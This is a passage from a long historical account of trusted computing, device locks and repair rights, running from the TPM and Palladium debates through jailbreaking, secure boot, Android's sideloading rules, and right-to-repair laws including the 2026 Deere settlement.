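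Safford, a researcher at IBM, defended the chip in a personal capacity, but not Palladium or DRM, which he called "stupid". He had a chip running under both Windows and Linux and tested his claims on it. Anderson's first version had said that the chip controlled start-up, checked hardware against an approved list and disabled pirated software. Safford answered that the chip only responded to requests, and that the specification included no approved list or blacklist. He also pointed out that a chip for DRM would have to resist physical attack by its owner, and that the designers had not built this one to do so. He compared blaming the chip for DRM to banning encryption because terrorists use it.

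Safford was right about the chip, and Anderson called it a passive monitor in his revised version. But Anderson now expected Palladium to do the checking and predicted that the chip would eventually move inside the main processor, where owners would find it harder to attack. Safford dismissed such forecasts as speculation. Schoen's criticism did not depend on them, because it concerned attestation as the alliance had specified it. He also pointed out that buyers had no good way to check whether a manufacturer had built the chip as specified or had added a back door, a problem neither side had solved.

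### The darknet argument

In November 2002, four engineers who worked on Palladium argued that locks could not stop the copying of popular films and music. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, wrote for themselves rather than for Microsoft. By "darknet" they meant all the ways in which people share digital copies, including file-sharing services, copied discs and passwords sent by email. Their argument rests on three assumptions:

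1. Some users will get any widely distributed work in a form they can copy.
2. Users will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link the users.

If these assumptions hold, one buyer who breaks the lock and shares the result can supply everyone who wants a free copy. Suppose one buyer in 100,000 is able and willing to do this. If a million people buy a film, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000, or about 99.995 percent. The locks on the other copies then achieve little, because anyone can download the unlocked one. If only five people receive a confidential memo, the same calculation puts the chance of a leak at about one in 20,000.

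Palladium's designers had tried to limit the damage when someone broke one machine's protections. Manferdelli said that the secrets extracted from one computer would not help anyone attack another. This would have prevented a repeat of DeCSS, a single program that unlocked DVDs for everybody. But the engineers' argument holds even if the method of attack cannot spread, because the unlocked film still can. England and colleagues accepted this in their technical account of Palladium, writing that a distributor of popular entertainment must assume that some customers will get around the copy protection.

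The engineers also discussed requiring every device to look for a watermark, a hidden mark in a film or song, and to refuse unauthorized copies. Senator Hollings's bill was a step toward such a requirement. The engineers thought people would prefer devices without the detector, and that attackers would soon extract the secret key that all the detectors shared. Manufacturers would then have to replace hardware that customers expected to keep for years.

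The paper's argument excludes military, industrial and personal secrets, because their owners do not distribute them widely. It also depends on sharing being easy. If people could exchange files only within isolated groups of friends, even a weak lock would work well, since somebody in each group would have to break it. Courts had already closed Napster, a file-sharing service with a central index, and could pursue people who shared large collections. The engineers still expected popular works to pass quickly between overlapping groups, such as a student's family, friends and dormitory. They did not measure how quickly, but said it would be useful to do so. Locks can also be worth having if they delay copying during the weeks when a film earns most of its money.

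"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" advised sellers to compete with the darknet on convenience and price. A locked song is less useful than a free copy, so a seller might earn more by removing the lock. Apple's iTunes store removed the locks from all its music in 2009, although film services kept theirs.

### What reached the PC

Palladium needed new processors, keyboards and programs, and a Microsoft vice president told Levy that the company would have to ship 100 million units "before it really makes a difference". Microsoft renamed it Next-Generation Secure Computing Base (NGSCB) in January 2003, and that May it promised a test version for the following year. In 2004 it said it was redesigning the system, partly because software companies did not want to rewrite their programs. When Windows Vista went on sale to businesses in late 2006, the main part of the plan that remained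 was BitLocker, which encrypts a computer's disk. Bad publicity may have contributed to the cutback, but the difficulty of changing so many products at once is probably enough to explain it.

BitLocker can use the TPM chip to seal the disk's key to the register values of a normal start-up. If a thief starts a stolen laptop with other software, the values differ and the chip does not release the key. An owner who changes her own start-up software can type in a recovery key instead. As long as she controls that key, she is protected against thieves and can override the chip. In January 2026 the GNU Project's *Proprietary Insecurity* complained that Windows reports its encryption keys to Microsoft, which cannot then refuse to give them to the FBI. This is too sweeping, because BitLocker also lets people print the recovery key or save it to a file. But a copy stored with Microsoft gives the company,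 and a government that can compel it, a way into the disk.

The chip spread much further than Palladium. Manufacturers built it into business laptops and later into most PCs, and Windows 11 required it. Engineers also answered part of the privacy objection. Each chip has a unique key, so websites that saw it could all recognize the computer. In the alliance's first scheme, a third party checked the key and issued the computer pseudonyms, but users had to trust this party not to reveal their identities. Back called the scheme broken and said that cryptography could certify a chip without users having to trust a third party.

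The alliance's successor, the Trusted Computing Group, added such a method, called direct anonymous attestation, to version 1.2 of the specification. An issuer signs a secret number inside the chip without seeing it. The chip can later prove to a website that it holds a signed number without revealing the number or the signature. If a website wants to recognize returning visitors, the chip can give it a pseudonym that can't be used to track them on other sites. This hides which computer is making the report, but the report still identifies the software the computer is running, so the website can turn away a visitor with the wrong browser.

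Several of Anderson's predictions for the PC proved wrong. He had warned that by 2008 people might find the cost of turning the technology off "simply intolerable", but most owners never had to make the choice. He had also expected it to undermine free software, but by August 2003 *Bear* (MacDonald, Smith and colleagues, 2003) had described using the chip to protect a Linux computer. He was right that the chip's functions would later move into the main processor, as happened in many Intel and AMD products. He was also right that remote deletion would happen, though Amazon did not need a TPM chip to remove *1984* from its customers' Kindles.

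Attestation had trouble getting started on PCs because somebody has to certify the chips. Safford wrote in 2002 that IBM had never recorded the keys it would need for this, because no customer had asked. A website that required attestation would have turned away almost everyone. In 2015 Stallman called the chips then in PCs "not dangerous", since they had failed as a basis for DRM. By 2022 he thought the threat had become real. Newer TPM chips supported attestation properly, and Google was using a similar check on Android phones. Some banking apps would not run on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android, so its users were in much the same position as Schoen's visitor with the wrong browser.

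## Locked phones, consoles and PCs (2006–2026)

While Microsoft was scaling Palladium back, other companies were already selling households computers that ran only approved software. One was TiVo, whose video recorder used Linux, an operating-system core that anyone may copy and change. TiVo published its version of the code, as the licence required, but the recorder checked the software's signature at start-up and would not run any version its owner had altered.

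### A licence that demands the keys

Linux is distributed under version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), published by Richard Stallman's Free Software Foundation. Anyone who passes on a GPL program must also supply its source code, the form that programmers edit, so that the recipient can change it. The Foundation believed TiVo had followed the licence's wording but defeated its purpose, so version 3, published in June 2007, added a clause against what the Foundation called tivoization. According to GNU's *A Quick Guide to GPLv3*, the distributor must provide whatever information or data an owner needs to install modified software on the device. This may be a signing key, but the distributor can choose any method that works.

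The Free Software Foundation's *GPLv3 Third Discussion Draft Rationale* (2007) explains how the Foundation narrowed the clause during drafting. At first it covered every device. The third draft limited it to consumer products and things built into homes. Companies and governments had said they sometimes preferred systems outside their own control, while household buyers had too little market power to refuse a lock. The Foundation left out medical implants because regulators might have good reasons to stop inexpert changes. It also allowed software that nobody could change, such as code burned into a chip, because it objected to manufacturers keeping the ability to change the software while denying it to the owner.

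If an owner uses the clause, the manufacturer need not provide support, warranty or updates for the modified software. The device may be denied network access if the modification seriously harms the network or breaks its rules for communication, but not merely because the owner has changed something.

Ten maintainers of the Linux kernel had already rejected the second draft in *The Dangers and Problems with GPLv3* (Bottomley, Chehab and colleagues, 2006). They disliked media companies' locks but would not accept a licence that restricted how people used the software. They thought that defining abuse of DRM was a political matter, and that the Foundation's attempts kept catching harmless uses of encryption. The narrower third draft partly addressed the complaint about encryption, but the two sides still disagreed about whether TiVo was exercising its own freedom to use Linux or restricting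 its customers' freedom to do so. The Foundation took the second view in its guide, saying that the GPL only stops people from restricting others.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, sided with TiVo, calling its conduct "perfectly morally right" in a mailing-list discussion, *Dual-Licensing Linux Kernel with GPL V2 and GPL V3* (2007). He later wrote there that people who disliked the box and its terms should not buy it. That advice assumes that buyers know about the lock and can find an unlocked alternative, which the Foundation doubted.

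Changing the licence would also have been difficult in practice, because Linux uses version 2 only and the change would have required written permission from everyone who had contributed a legally significant amount of code (Szmidt, 2006, *Kernel developers' position on GPLv3*). Many other programs use version 3, but the kernel stayed with version 2. Android phones run on that kernel, so their manufacturers could lock it without supplying keys.

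### Legal permission to open an iPhone

Apple did not need Linux for the iPhone, and it locked the phone more strictly than TiVo had locked its recorders. The phone's firmware checked every app and blocked any that Apple had not approved for its store. Owners responded by jailbreaking their phones, which means opening a device to software its maker has not approved. According to EFF, more than a million iPhone owners had reportedly done so by 2010 to run other apps or change wireless provider.

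EFF asked the U.S. Copyright Office to exempt phone jailbreaking from section 1201 in the procedure the Office holds every three years. The Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2010) sets out EFF's arguments. EFF argued that some jailbreaks only added software, which Apple's licence arguably allowed. If a jailbreak did copy or alter the firmware, EFF said, the phone's owner also owned that copy and could adapt it. EFF also argued that private changes made to run other programs were fair use in any case.

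The Office accepted the fair-use argument. Marybeth Peters, the Register of Copyrights, found that unapproved apps did not harm Apple's interests as a copyright owner. IT World Canada's *Apple loses bid to criminalize iPhone jailbreaking* quotes her conclusion that Apple was objecting "as a manufacturer and distributor of a device". She distinguished protecting a copyrighted work from protecting a business, as the judges in the garage-door case had done six years earlier.

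The exemption permitted owners to jailbreak their phones, but Stanford CIS (2010), a law school centre, noted that it might not stop Apple from disabling modified iPhones. In the next round, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2012) renewed the exemption for phones but refused to extend it to tablets for lack of evidence. An owner could therefore legally jailbreak an iPhone but not an iPad running much the same software. The Office added tablets in 2015.

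The legal permission to jailbreak remains, but it has become harder to use. A jailbreak depends on a mistake in Apple's software or hardware, and Apple fixes the mistakes it learns of. Jailbreaks that worked on current phones were common in the early 2010s and rare a decade later.

### Sony withdraws Linux from the PlayStation

When the PlayStation 3 went on sale in 2006, Sony let owners install Linux beside its own system, though it restricted Linux's access to the graphics chip. Researchers bought the consoles to build cheap supercomputers. In January 2010 George Hotz, who had earlier unlocked an iPhone, announced that he had used the Linux option to get past the console's protections. Sony removed the option with an update that April, citing security. Owners who declined the update lost online play and could not run new games that required it.

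That December, a group called fail0verflow showed how to calculate the private key with which Sony signed software. Each signature needs a fresh secret number, k. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The first depends only on k, and the second is

s = (h + r × x) / k

where h is the hash of the file, x is the private key, and all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed prime number. Sony had used the same k every time. With two signed files, anyone could subtract one equation from the other and solve for both secrets:

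k = (h₁ − h₂) / (s₁ − s₂)

x = (s₁ × k − h₁) / r

The signed files contained every number needed. The group argued that the console had stayed secure for years because people who wanted Linux already had it, and that Sony gave them a reason to attack it by withdrawing that option. The timing fits, although the mistake would have been just as damaging whenever somebody looked for it. Hotz published a key in January 2011. Sony sued him, partly under section 1201, and they settled within months. Sony later paid $3.75 million to settle a class action by owners who had lost the Linux option.

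### Switches that manufacturers built in

Windows 8, released in 2012, brought secure boot to ordinary PCs. Secure boot was meant to stop malicious software that loads before the operating system and can then hide from it. New PCs came with Microsoft's keys, and Linux developers feared that owners would no longer be able to install other operating systems. Microsoft's certification rules partly addressed this fear by requiring manufacturers to let anyone physically present at a PC with an Intel-type processor turn secure boot off or install different keys. But the rules also required manufacturers to make turning it off impossible on tablets with ARM processors.

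Matthew Garrett, a Linux developer, found a way to run Linux with the check on. He wrote a small loader, called shim, that Microsoft would sign, and shim then checked the rest of the system against keys chosen by the Linux distributor or the owner. Beginners no longer had to change firmware settings, but the method depended on Microsoft continuing to sign the loader. From Windows 10 in 2015, Microsoft let PC manufacturers decide whether to include an option to turn the check off, and most kept it. The ARM tablets sold poorly. When Microsoft ended support for their software in 2023, owners still had no approved way to install another system.

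Google's first Chromebook laptop had a physical developer switch in its battery compartment, and later models replaced it with a combination of keys. Turning the switch on erases the files stored on the machine, so a thief cannot use it to read them. A warning then briefly delays every start-up, so the next person to use the laptop can see that its protection is off. Chromebooks still have the switch, though a school or company that manages them can disable it.

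Starting with the Nexus One in 2010, Google's own Android phones let the owner unlock the start-up program by connecting the phone to a computer and entering a command, which also erased the phone's data. Google's Pixel phones also let the owner install another operating system's key and lock the phone again, so that secure boot protected the system the owner had chosen. Other manufacturers gave owners less control. Many phones sold through American carriers could never be unlocked, and in 2025 Samsung removed the unlocking option from its new software.

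### Lockdown and certainty

In a talk in late 2011, the writer and campaigner Cory Doctorow tried to explain what these disputes had in common. He said that regulators and companies kept asking for a computer that would run every program except one they disliked. Nobody knows how to build one, and the nearest substitute is a computer with a hidden program that watches for forbidden acts and that the owner cannot remove. In *The Coming Civil War over General Purpose Computing*, Doctorow (2012) argued that such programs fail against skilled attackers. He also argued that they make computers less secure, because anyone who hijacks the hidden program can hide from the owner too.

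A result that Alan Turing proved in 1936 supports part of this. If a filter could always tell whether a program would ever copy a film, it could also be used to tell whether any harmless program ever finishes. Someone could add an instruction to copy a film at the end of the harmless program, and the new program would copy the film only if the original finished. Turing showed that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it finishes. Apple and Sony avoided the problem by blocking everything they had not approved, including harmless programs. Doctorow also said that locks are always broken almost immediately, but the later iPhones are evidence against that claim.

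In the 2012 talk, Doctorow surprised some of his audience by defending the TPM chip, and he contrasted two ways of using it. Under "lockdown", the machine starts only software signed with a key on its built-in list. Under "certainty", the owner chooses which keys to trust, and the machine reports what it finds and lets her decide. On a PC, the firmware does this checking and the chip keeps the record. His example of lockdown was the iPhone. Android let people run any code by ticking a box, but gave them no way to know before start-up what they were about to run, so it offered "freedom, but not certainty". A Pixel phone locked with a key its owner chose comes close to offering both.

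Doctorow was less sure what should happen when a computer's user does not own it. If owners may control their machines completely, an employer may see everything its staff do on company laptops, including a message from a spouse about a fatal illness. A lender could make leased artificial legs walk back to the depot after a missed payment. In 2006, during a software licence dispute, customers' cars stayed locked in a robotic garage in Hoboken, New Jersey, until the garage's owners paid.

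Doctorow proposed a design for one such case, a visitor to an internet café. A small start-up program would freeze and encrypt the café's system, then start the visitor's own system from a memory stick. Afterwards it would delete the visitor's files and restore the café's system. This would stop the café from spying on the visitor and the visitor from leaving a virus behind. The design works because the café and the visitor use the computer at different times and want different things from it. It does not help with the legs, because a company that cannot repossess them may refuse to lease them to poor people at all. He admitted that he had no general solution.

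His account of lockdown mostly blamed governments and companies. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, had already given users' choices a larger role in *The Future of the Internet – And How to Stop It* (2008). He called the PC "generative" because anyone could write a program for it and share it with everyone else. That openness produced the spreadsheet and the web browser, but it also let strangers distribute viruses. Zittrain argued that as attacks grew worse, people would choose devices that only the manufacturer could change, and governments would then order manufacturers to use that control. He suggested dividing a PC into a protected part for important work and an open part for experiments, much as Palladium would have done.

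The success of the iPhone is some evidence for Zittrain's argument, though people also bought it for its screen, camera and apps. His argument is a serious problem for anyone who relies on an owner's switch. Most people won't use the switch, and some who do will be following a criminal's instructions.

### What an unlocked machine cannot do

By the 2020s, owners could still turn many of these limits off, but other companies had begun to check whether they had. Windows 11, released in 2021, officially required a TPM 2.0 chip and a PC capable of secure boot. Microsoft ended ordinary support for Windows 10 in October 2025, so owners of older PCs had to replace them, get a temporary support extension, install Windows 11 against Microsoft's advice or switch to another operating system. The requirement did not stop anyone from running Linux. But some competitive games, including Battlefield 6,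 would not start unless secure boot was on, because their publishers wanted to block cheating software.

App developers can use remote attestation to check phones. An Android app requests a signed verdict on the phone from Google's Play Integrity service, and the developer's server reads it. The verdict has three levels, and the stricter two normally require a system that Google has certified. Some banks turn away users of GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android. Its developers object that a certified phone can pass the middle level after years without security updates, while their own fully updated system fails. Android also has a more neutral form of attestation that banks could use to accept GrapheneOS, but this would take extra work for a small number of customers, and few banks have done it. Apple offers developers a similar check on iPhones.

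In 2023 four Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have brought attestation to the web. A website could ask the browser for a signed statement about the device, to help detect bots and advertising fraud. The engineers saw that sites might accept only approved browsers, so they suggested that browsers withhold the statement in a small, random share of cases. A site that rejected every visitor without a statement would then turn away some people using approved browsers too. This was weaker than owner override, because the owner could not choose when it happened and sites could have lobbied to have it removed. Mozilla, Brave and Vivaldi, which make rival browsers, opposed the plan. Google dropped it that November but kept a narrower project for web pages shown inside Android apps. Apple had met far less resistance in 2022 when it added a milder check to Safari, which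 lets a site check the device instead of making the user solve a CAPTCHA.

### Android's one-day wait

Google has since changed the tick box that Doctorow described. In August 2025 it announced that developers would have to verify their identity and register their apps, including those distributed outside Google's store. Under Google's (2025) timetable, this would apply from September 2026 to any app installed on a certified phone (one that comes with Google's own apps and services) in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore or Thailand.

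F-Droid, a non-profit store for free software, warned that the rule could shut it down, as Ticong (2025) reported in *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google's New Decree*. F-Droid published an open letter against the plan, and CADE's *Civil society groups oppose Google's planned mandatory developer registration for Android* lists the Free Software Foundation and the Tor Project among the signatories. EFF also signed and argued that registration could help Google keep its app-store monopoly just as a court was ordering it to stop punishing developers who used competing stores.

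Google then made concessions. Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, announced an "advanced flow" for owners who want apps from unverified developers. Simons (2026), in *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January*, lists the steps, which come to this:

1. Open the phone's developer options and allow apps from unverified developers.
2. Unlock the phone again and confirm that nobody is applying pressure.
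3. Restart it, which cuts off any call or remote connection a scammer is using.
4. Wait 24 hours.
5. Return to the setting and allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely.

Forsythe, who manages Android app safety at Google, explained that scammers stay on the phone with their victims and talk them through every warning. A wait gives the victim time to think or ask for help. This is an example of Zittrain's problem, and a delay suits it better than a ban because an owner who wants the app can still install it after the wait. Forsythe also cited an estimate that scams cost consumers $442 billion in a year, but that figure covers scams in general, so it does not show how much the rule would save.

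Google's Mishaal Rahman, quoted in TechRepublic's *Google Tightens Android Sideloading*, said registering developers would make it harder for criminals to release new harmful apps quickly after Google had removed the first. Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rule, replies that criminals can register too, and that dissidents often cannot safely give their names. It also objects that the advanced flow for installing unregistered developers' apps runs through Google's services, so Google could tighten or remove it without updating the operating system. Owners of Sony's PlayStation 3 had relied on a similar official option until Sony removed it.

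The rule that took effect on 30 September 2026 was narrower than originally planned. It began with apps from seven stores, including Google's, Samsung's and Xiaomi's, according to Google's *Android developer verification*. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that these stores will apply the rule worldwide from January 2027, and that Google will extend it to all other app sources over the following months. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without paying a fee or showing identification. An owner can also avoid the wait by installing an app from a computer with Google's developer tool.

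Google says that registered apps already account for more than 99 percent of installations. Most owners will therefore notice no change, but the figure does not measure how many small developers make the remaining apps. The rule also does not apply to phones without Google's services. The makers of LineageOS, another modified version of Android, have said they will not adopt it (Sharma, 2026, *There's one group of Android users Google's new sideloading rules won't affect*). LineageOS users can install any app, but a banking app that requires a certified phone may still not run.

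## Right to repair: from car mechanics to state law (2012–2026)

Farmers, mechanics and repair shops wanted to restore broken machines to the condition in which they were sold, and they increasingly needed the maker's software to do it. Their aim was narrower than that of owners who jailbroke phones and consoles to run software the maker had not approved.

### How repair came to depend on the maker

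A modern car or tractor contains many small computers, called controllers, which run functions such as fuel injection. In its *Amended Complaint* (2025) against the manufacturer Deere & Company, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer agency, says some large tractors and combine harvesters have more than 20. When a sensor reading falls outside its expected range, a controller stores a diagnostic trouble code, a number that identifies the fault. A mechanic needs software to read all the codes, watch the sensors' live readings and clear the codes after the repair.

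Only Deere's authorized dealers had the full version of its software for this, Service ADVISOR. From 2017 farmers could subscribe to a limited version, which in early 2025 cost $3,160 for the first year. It gave limited diagnostic information, left out Deere's database of known faults and solutions, and could not install software on a controller. A farmer could therefore bolt in a new controller, but only a dealer could download the file for that machine from Deere's server and make the part work.

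This is a form of parts pairing, which means tying a part to one device by software, so that a replacement works badly or not at all without the maker's approval. Phones use it too, storing the serial numbers of the screen, battery and camera and comparing them with the numbers read from the parts. HP's printers check only that a cartridge has an HP chip, but a paired phone may reject a genuine screen taken from an identical phone. Some parts need software, for instance to calibrate a new sensor, so the dispute is mainly about who may have that software.

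### One fault on a tractor

*How to Diagnose and Replace an EGR Delta Pressure Sensor*, by Western Equipment, a company that services Deere machines, follows one fault on a Deere 8235R tractor. The engine sends some exhaust gas back into its cylinders, and a sensor measures a pressure difference that shows how much is flowing.

1. The owner reported code 2659.15, meaning that the flow was too high.
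2. The technician connected Service ADVISOR and found two more codes. One pointed to the sensor's circuit, and the other showed that the tractor was limiting its engine power.
3. He checked the wiring with a meter. The power supply was a steady 5 volts and the signal about 2.5 volts, both correct.
4. Service ADVISOR still showed pressure with the engine off, and even after he had unbolted the sensor. The sensor was therefore faulty.
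5. He plugged in a new sensor, cleared the codes and ran a cycle that cleans the exhaust system. No codes came back.

A farmer with a wrench and a voltmeter could have done much of this work. But the wiring tests found nothing wrong, and the software revealed the false reading.

Farmers often cannot tell in advance whether they will need a dealer. The FTC examined the codes for 14 families of Deere equipment and found 2,958 that only a dealer could resolve. Only 185 of those (6 percent) came with a message telling the owner to contact one. *'Right-to-repair' fight extends from iPhones to tractors* (Belz, 2020) describes a Minnesota farmer whose $120,000 tractor displayed an error code and cut its engine to half power, so he had to ask the dealership to send someone with a computer. Walter Schweitzer, president of the Montana Farmers Union, waited a month and paid $5,000 for a repair that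 he estimated he could have done in a day with $500 of parts, according to The Missouri Times. The delay can cost more than the repair. A Colorado farmer whose combine broke down at harvest told Fortune (2023) that he waited five days for a technician and that such a wait can cost $85,000 a day.

### Massachusetts votes twice

Car mechanics met the problem first. In November 2012, Massachusetts voters approved a law, with about 86 percent of the vote, requiring carmakers to sell independent garages the same diagnostic tools and information that their dealers received. The legislature had already passed a compromise version, and it merged the two in 2013. To avoid facing a different law in every state, carmakers' trade associations signed an agreement in January 2014 with groups representing garages and parts sellers. The agreement extended the main terms to the whole country, and in return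 those groups stopped campaigning for more state laws.

The law largely left out the data that cars send wirelessly to their makers. Garages feared that a carmaker would learn of a fault before they did and direct the driver to a dealer. In November 2020, 75 percent of Massachusetts voters approved a second law, which required cars that send such data to have an open system, starting with model year 2022. The owner could then use a phone app to let a garage read the data and send the car the commands needed for a repair. The two sides spent about $50 million on the campaign, most of it from parts retailers and carmakers.

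The carmakers sued, and in June 2023 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration told them not to comply. It warned that an attacker who misused open remote access could steer or brake cars, perhaps many at once. The objection was serious because the law covered commands as well as data. But in August the agency accepted that carmakers could satisfy the law with a short-range connection such as Bluetooth, which would let garages work on cars nearby but force an attacker to get close to each one. A federal judge rejected the carmakers' lawsuit in February 2025. Maine's voters had passed a similar law in 2023.

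### Safety, theft and trade secrets

Makers of phones and appliances defended restrictions on repair as a safety measure, arguing that an untrained repairer might puncture a lithium battery and start a fire. Congress asked the FTC to examine such claims, and in May 2021 the agency reported "scant evidence" for them. Makers had not shown that independent shops injured more people than authorized ones did, or were more likely to misuse the personal data on customers' devices. Few people had collected figures, so the finding does not prove that independent repair is equally safe. But the makers were asking for the restriction and were in the best position to supply the evidence.

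The security argument for parts pairing is stronger, because a thief can sell a stolen phone for parts, and a tampered fingerprint sensor could let someone else into the phone. But pairing can prevent this without blocking honest repairs. In April 2024 Apple said it would let repairers fit used Apple parts to newer iPhones, while restricting parts from phones that owners had marked as lost or stolen.

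As for trade secrets, repairers generally need a working tool, not the code behind it. The FTC noted that even Deere's dealers could neither read nor change the source code of the files they installed. State repair laws generally protect trade secrets, though makers and repairers can disagree about how much a manual must reveal.

### The state electronics laws

New York passed the first broad law for consumer electronics in June 2022, by 145 votes to 1 in the Assembly and 59 to 4 in the Senate. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after obtaining changes that weakened it. For example, a maker that cites a safety risk may sell a whole assembly instead of just the failed component. California followed in 2023, with no votes against the bill on final passage. Apple had opposed such laws for years but supported California's.

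Oregon's law of March 2024 went further by restricting parts pairing. A maker may not use it to stop a working replacement part from functioning, to reduce the device's performance, or to display misleading warnings about the part. Apple opposed this provision, while Google supported the bill. Texas unanimously passed a less demanding law in 2025. According to *Right to Repair in 2026* (2026), a guide from the Tech Care Association, a trade group for repair shops, the Texas law lets makers require remote authorization before a part or tool works.

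| | What makers must do | Notable limits | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York (in force December 2023) | Supply parts, tools and manuals for electronics made from July 2023 | Excludes home appliances and products sold only to businesses or governments | Attorney general; up to $500 per violation |
| California (July 2024) | Supply them for three years after production ends, or seven if the wholesale price is $100 or more | Excludes game consoles and alarm systems | State, counties and cities; $1,000 a day, more for repeat violations |
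| Oregon (January 2025) | Supply them, and not use parts pairing to block repairs | Pairing rule covers only devices made from 2025; excludes game consoles | Attorney general, from July 2027; up to $1,000 a day |
| Texas (September 2026) | Supply them within a year of a device's first sale in the state | Allows remote authorization | Attorney general |

None of these four laws covers cars or farm machines.

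Published counts of repair laws differ because they cover different products and dates. Techdirt's *‘Right To Repair’ State Laws Continue To Surge, But Enforcement Remains Nonexistent* (2026) lists eight states: Massachusetts, New York, Texas, Minnesota, Colorado, California, Oregon and Washington. It leaves out Connecticut, whose law took effect in July 2026, and Kansas, whose law applies only to equipment made for sale from July 2027. By December 2026, Connecticut and every state on Techdirt's list except Massachusetts had general electronics laws in force, eight states in all. Massachusetts and Maine had car laws, which brings the total to ten states. The number of statutes is higher, since Colorado alone has separate statutes for wheelchairs, farm equipment and electronics.

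State laws require makers to help with repairs, but they cannot lift the federal ban on circumvention, so repairers have had to seek exemptions from section 1201. In 2015 the Librarian of Congress let owners of cars and tractors break software locks to repair their vehicles. Deere had opposed this, arguing that buyers had only an implied licence to use the software in their machines. The 2018 exemption let owners hire someone to do the work and added phones and home appliances, and the 2021 exemption covered consumer devices in general. The Tech Care Association reports that the U.S. Copyright Office plans to recommend renewing the 2021 exemption. Exemptions do not permit the sale of circumvention tools or require makers to supply manuals and spare parts, so they help most when combined with a state law.

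### Deere's promise to farmers

In January 2023 Deere tried to settle the dispute by signing a memorandum with the American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest US farm organization. Deere promised to supply tools, software and documentation on fair and reasonable terms, and the Farm Bureau agreed to encourage its state branches not to support repair bills. The FTC says Deere then claimed that its lesser tool was enough to meet the promise, and used the memorandum to argue against legislation. Farmers told 404 Media that Deere followed the agreement inconsistently.

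The carmakers had signed their national agreement after Massachusetts passed a law, and the agreement extended that law's terms to other states, whereas Deere's agreement helped it avoid laws. Seven weeks after Deere's agreement, a Montana committee shelved two farm-repair bills, as Western Ag Network's *Montana Farmers Union Frustrated by Legislature's Failure to Act* (2023) reported. Minnesota left farm equipment out of its electronics law that year. Colorado passed a farm-equipment law, but according to the FTC, Deere went on offering the same lesser tool there as elsewhere.

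### The FTC sues

The FTC, Illinois and Minnesota sued Deere under antitrust law in January 2025, and Arizona, Michigan and Wisconsin soon joined the suit. They said Deere had a monopoly over the only tool that could complete every repair on its machines, and used it to keep farmers and independent mechanics out of the market for those repairs.

Deere's dealers do the repairs, so Deere itself profited from parts. Dealers use Deere parts almost exclusively, while farmers and independent mechanics often use cheaper ones. "If we get the machine in the shop we can control the parts", an executive explained. An employee wrote that few customers could afford the lesser tool, but that offering it would protect Deere from accusations of withholding it. Deere had also told legislators that open repair would lead owners to defeat emissions controls, and a dealer described environmental compliance as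 "the magic bullet to kill Right to Repair Legislation". The FTC chose these quotations to support its case, and no court has ruled on whether its allegations are true. But the quotations are hard to reconcile with Deere's public explanation that it was protecting safety and the environment.

Deere called the suit baseless and has said that fewer than 2 percent of repairs require reprogramming. The FTC replied that there were 1.8 million reprogrammings worldwide in the year to June 2023. It also argued that the restriction affected other repairs, because a farmer who might need a dealer for one fault will often have the dealer fix everything in the same visit.

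The company's main legal defence was that it could not monopolize repairs it did not sell. Judge Iain Johnston rejected this argument in June 2025 because Deere decided who could have the tool and so who could enter the market, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. He also found it plausible that farmers cannot work out the lifetime cost of repairs when they buy a tractor. This weakens the usual reply that a dissatisfied customer can choose another brand. Farmers also have few manufacturers to choose from, since three companies make 95 percent of the large tractors in North America, according to the Minnesota Farmers Union's *Right to Repair in Minnesota* (2024).

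Seven weeks after the ruling, John Deere (2025) launched PRO Service, a new tool with which owners could install software on replacement controllers.

### The settlement of July 2026

The parties filed a settlement on 8 July 2026. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), Deere agreed to the following terms, and to follow them while the judge decided whether to sign the order:

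- **Tools.** Owners and independent mechanics get repair resources equivalent to the dealers'. They can read and clear codes, install software on new controllers, reset electronic locks that prevent a repair and restart a machine after an emissions shutdown.
- **Price.** Terms must be "fair and reasonable", judged by seven factors that include what dealers pay, what the tool costs Deere and what owners can afford.
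- **New tools.** Deere must offer a new repair tool to everyone once more than half of its US dealer locations have it.
- **Dealers.** Deere must instruct its dealers to sell the tools to anyone who asks, and not to retaliate against customers who do their own repairs.
- **Duration.** The order lasts ten years, with regular reports to the FTC and the states. The court can extend it if Deere breaks it.
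- **Money.** Deere pays the five states $1 million towards their costs and admits no wrongdoing.

Most of the tools were due immediately. The rest, including a way to work offline in fields without a signal, were due by 31 December 2026. Some functions for another company's engines have to wait for that company's approval.

The order's price clause is a compromise. A Montana bill defined fair terms as the best price offered to any authorized repairer, and a dealers' group complained to Vice that this meant selling parts at dealer cost. The order makes dealer cost only one factor and does not specify its weight. The rule on new tools also leaves a gap, since Deere can give a tool to just under half of its dealer locations without offering it to farmers.

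Farmers had brought their own class action, which Deere agreed to settle in April 2026 for $99 million and similar promises about tools. Tsai (2026), in *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement*, quotes a report that class members would recover 26 to 53 percent of what dealers had overcharged them, compared with the usual 5 to 15 percent. But Farm Action's *John Deere Settlement* (2026) points out that lawyers may take up to $45 million in fees and $6 million in expenses. That would leave $48 million for more than 200,000 class members, or an average of at most $240 each if everyone claimed. This would pay for less than two hours' work at the dealers' rates of $130 to $200 an hour, though farmers with many hours of dealer repairs will get more. The judge is due to hold a final hearing on 19 January 2027, according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves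 Toward Approval* (2026).

It is too early to say how much farmers will use the repair access they won. Tsai also quotes a Wired report that PRO Service had about a thousand daily users after a year, while Americans own at least 1.8 million Deere farm machines. The daily count understates how many farmers have used the tool, since few need one every day. But Wired also found that many customers did not know PRO Service existed.

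### Laws without enforcers

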